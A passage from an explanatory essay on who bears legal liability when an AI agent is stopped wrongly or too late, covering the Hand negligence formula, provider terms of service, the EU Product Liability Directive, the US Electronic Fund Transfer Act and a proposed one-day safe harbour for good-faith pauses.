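The law can change the thresholds by shifting costs between parties. American negligence law has a version of the *C*/*H* rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. If courts applied this to stop buttons, the provider in the table would have to count the baker's $5,000.

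They may not get that far, because the baker would first have to show that the provider owed her a duty to act, and American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses between parties who have no contract. Perez says the idea of a "kill switch" leaves several questions unanswered, including who is responsible when a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be wrongful.

**The model provider** takes little legal risk when it stops a business customer. Mishcon de Reya notes that most AI contracts broadly permit suspension to comply with regulation, and Anthropic's 2025 terms also disclaimed liability for the customer's losses during a suspension. Gartner adds that most of these agreements weren't written for a government-ordered shutdown, so a customer might find grounds in the wording to challenge one. But a legal dispute would be expensive relative to the harm from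 a few days of late invoices. The father in San Francisco considered suing Google and decided it probably wasn't worth $7,000.

European law gives the provider more reason to stop an agent that might hurt someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but it can't use that defence if the defect comes from software it still controls, as most cloud-hosted agents are. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, so it could apply if an agent lets an oven set fire to someone's kitchen, but it doesn't cover money stolen from a business. A separate EU proposal on fault-based liability for AI might have helped the baker, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

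**The accounting firm** is more exposed to both kinds of mistake. It has promised the baker that it will pay the right people on time, so she may have a claim if it lets a fraud continue or stops her agent for no good reason. This gives the firm a fairly balanced incentive to avoid both, unless its contract excludes only one kind of claim.

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank can be liable to a consumer both for failing to make a transfer she properly ordered and for failing to stop a recurring payment when she asked in time. If the bank made an honest mistake, she can recover only the losses she can prove. A similar rule for AI agents would give a firm a reason to stop the right payment and let the others through.

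**The government** bears the least risk. US law generally bars claims for damages over officials' policy judgments, so a business that lost money in June would have little chance of recovering it from the Commerce Department. Compensation for mistaken orders, which the British amendment on data centres would allow, would shift some of *C* back to the government, but it might also make officials too cautious in a real emergency.

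A law could avoid some of that by protecting only short stops. Anyone who pauses an agent in good faith, on evidence they write down at the time, would owe nothing for the first day. After that, they would have to justify the pause or pay for the losses. During that first day, the baker's clerk could hold a suspicious payment, or an official could take a model offline, without worrying about a lawsuit.
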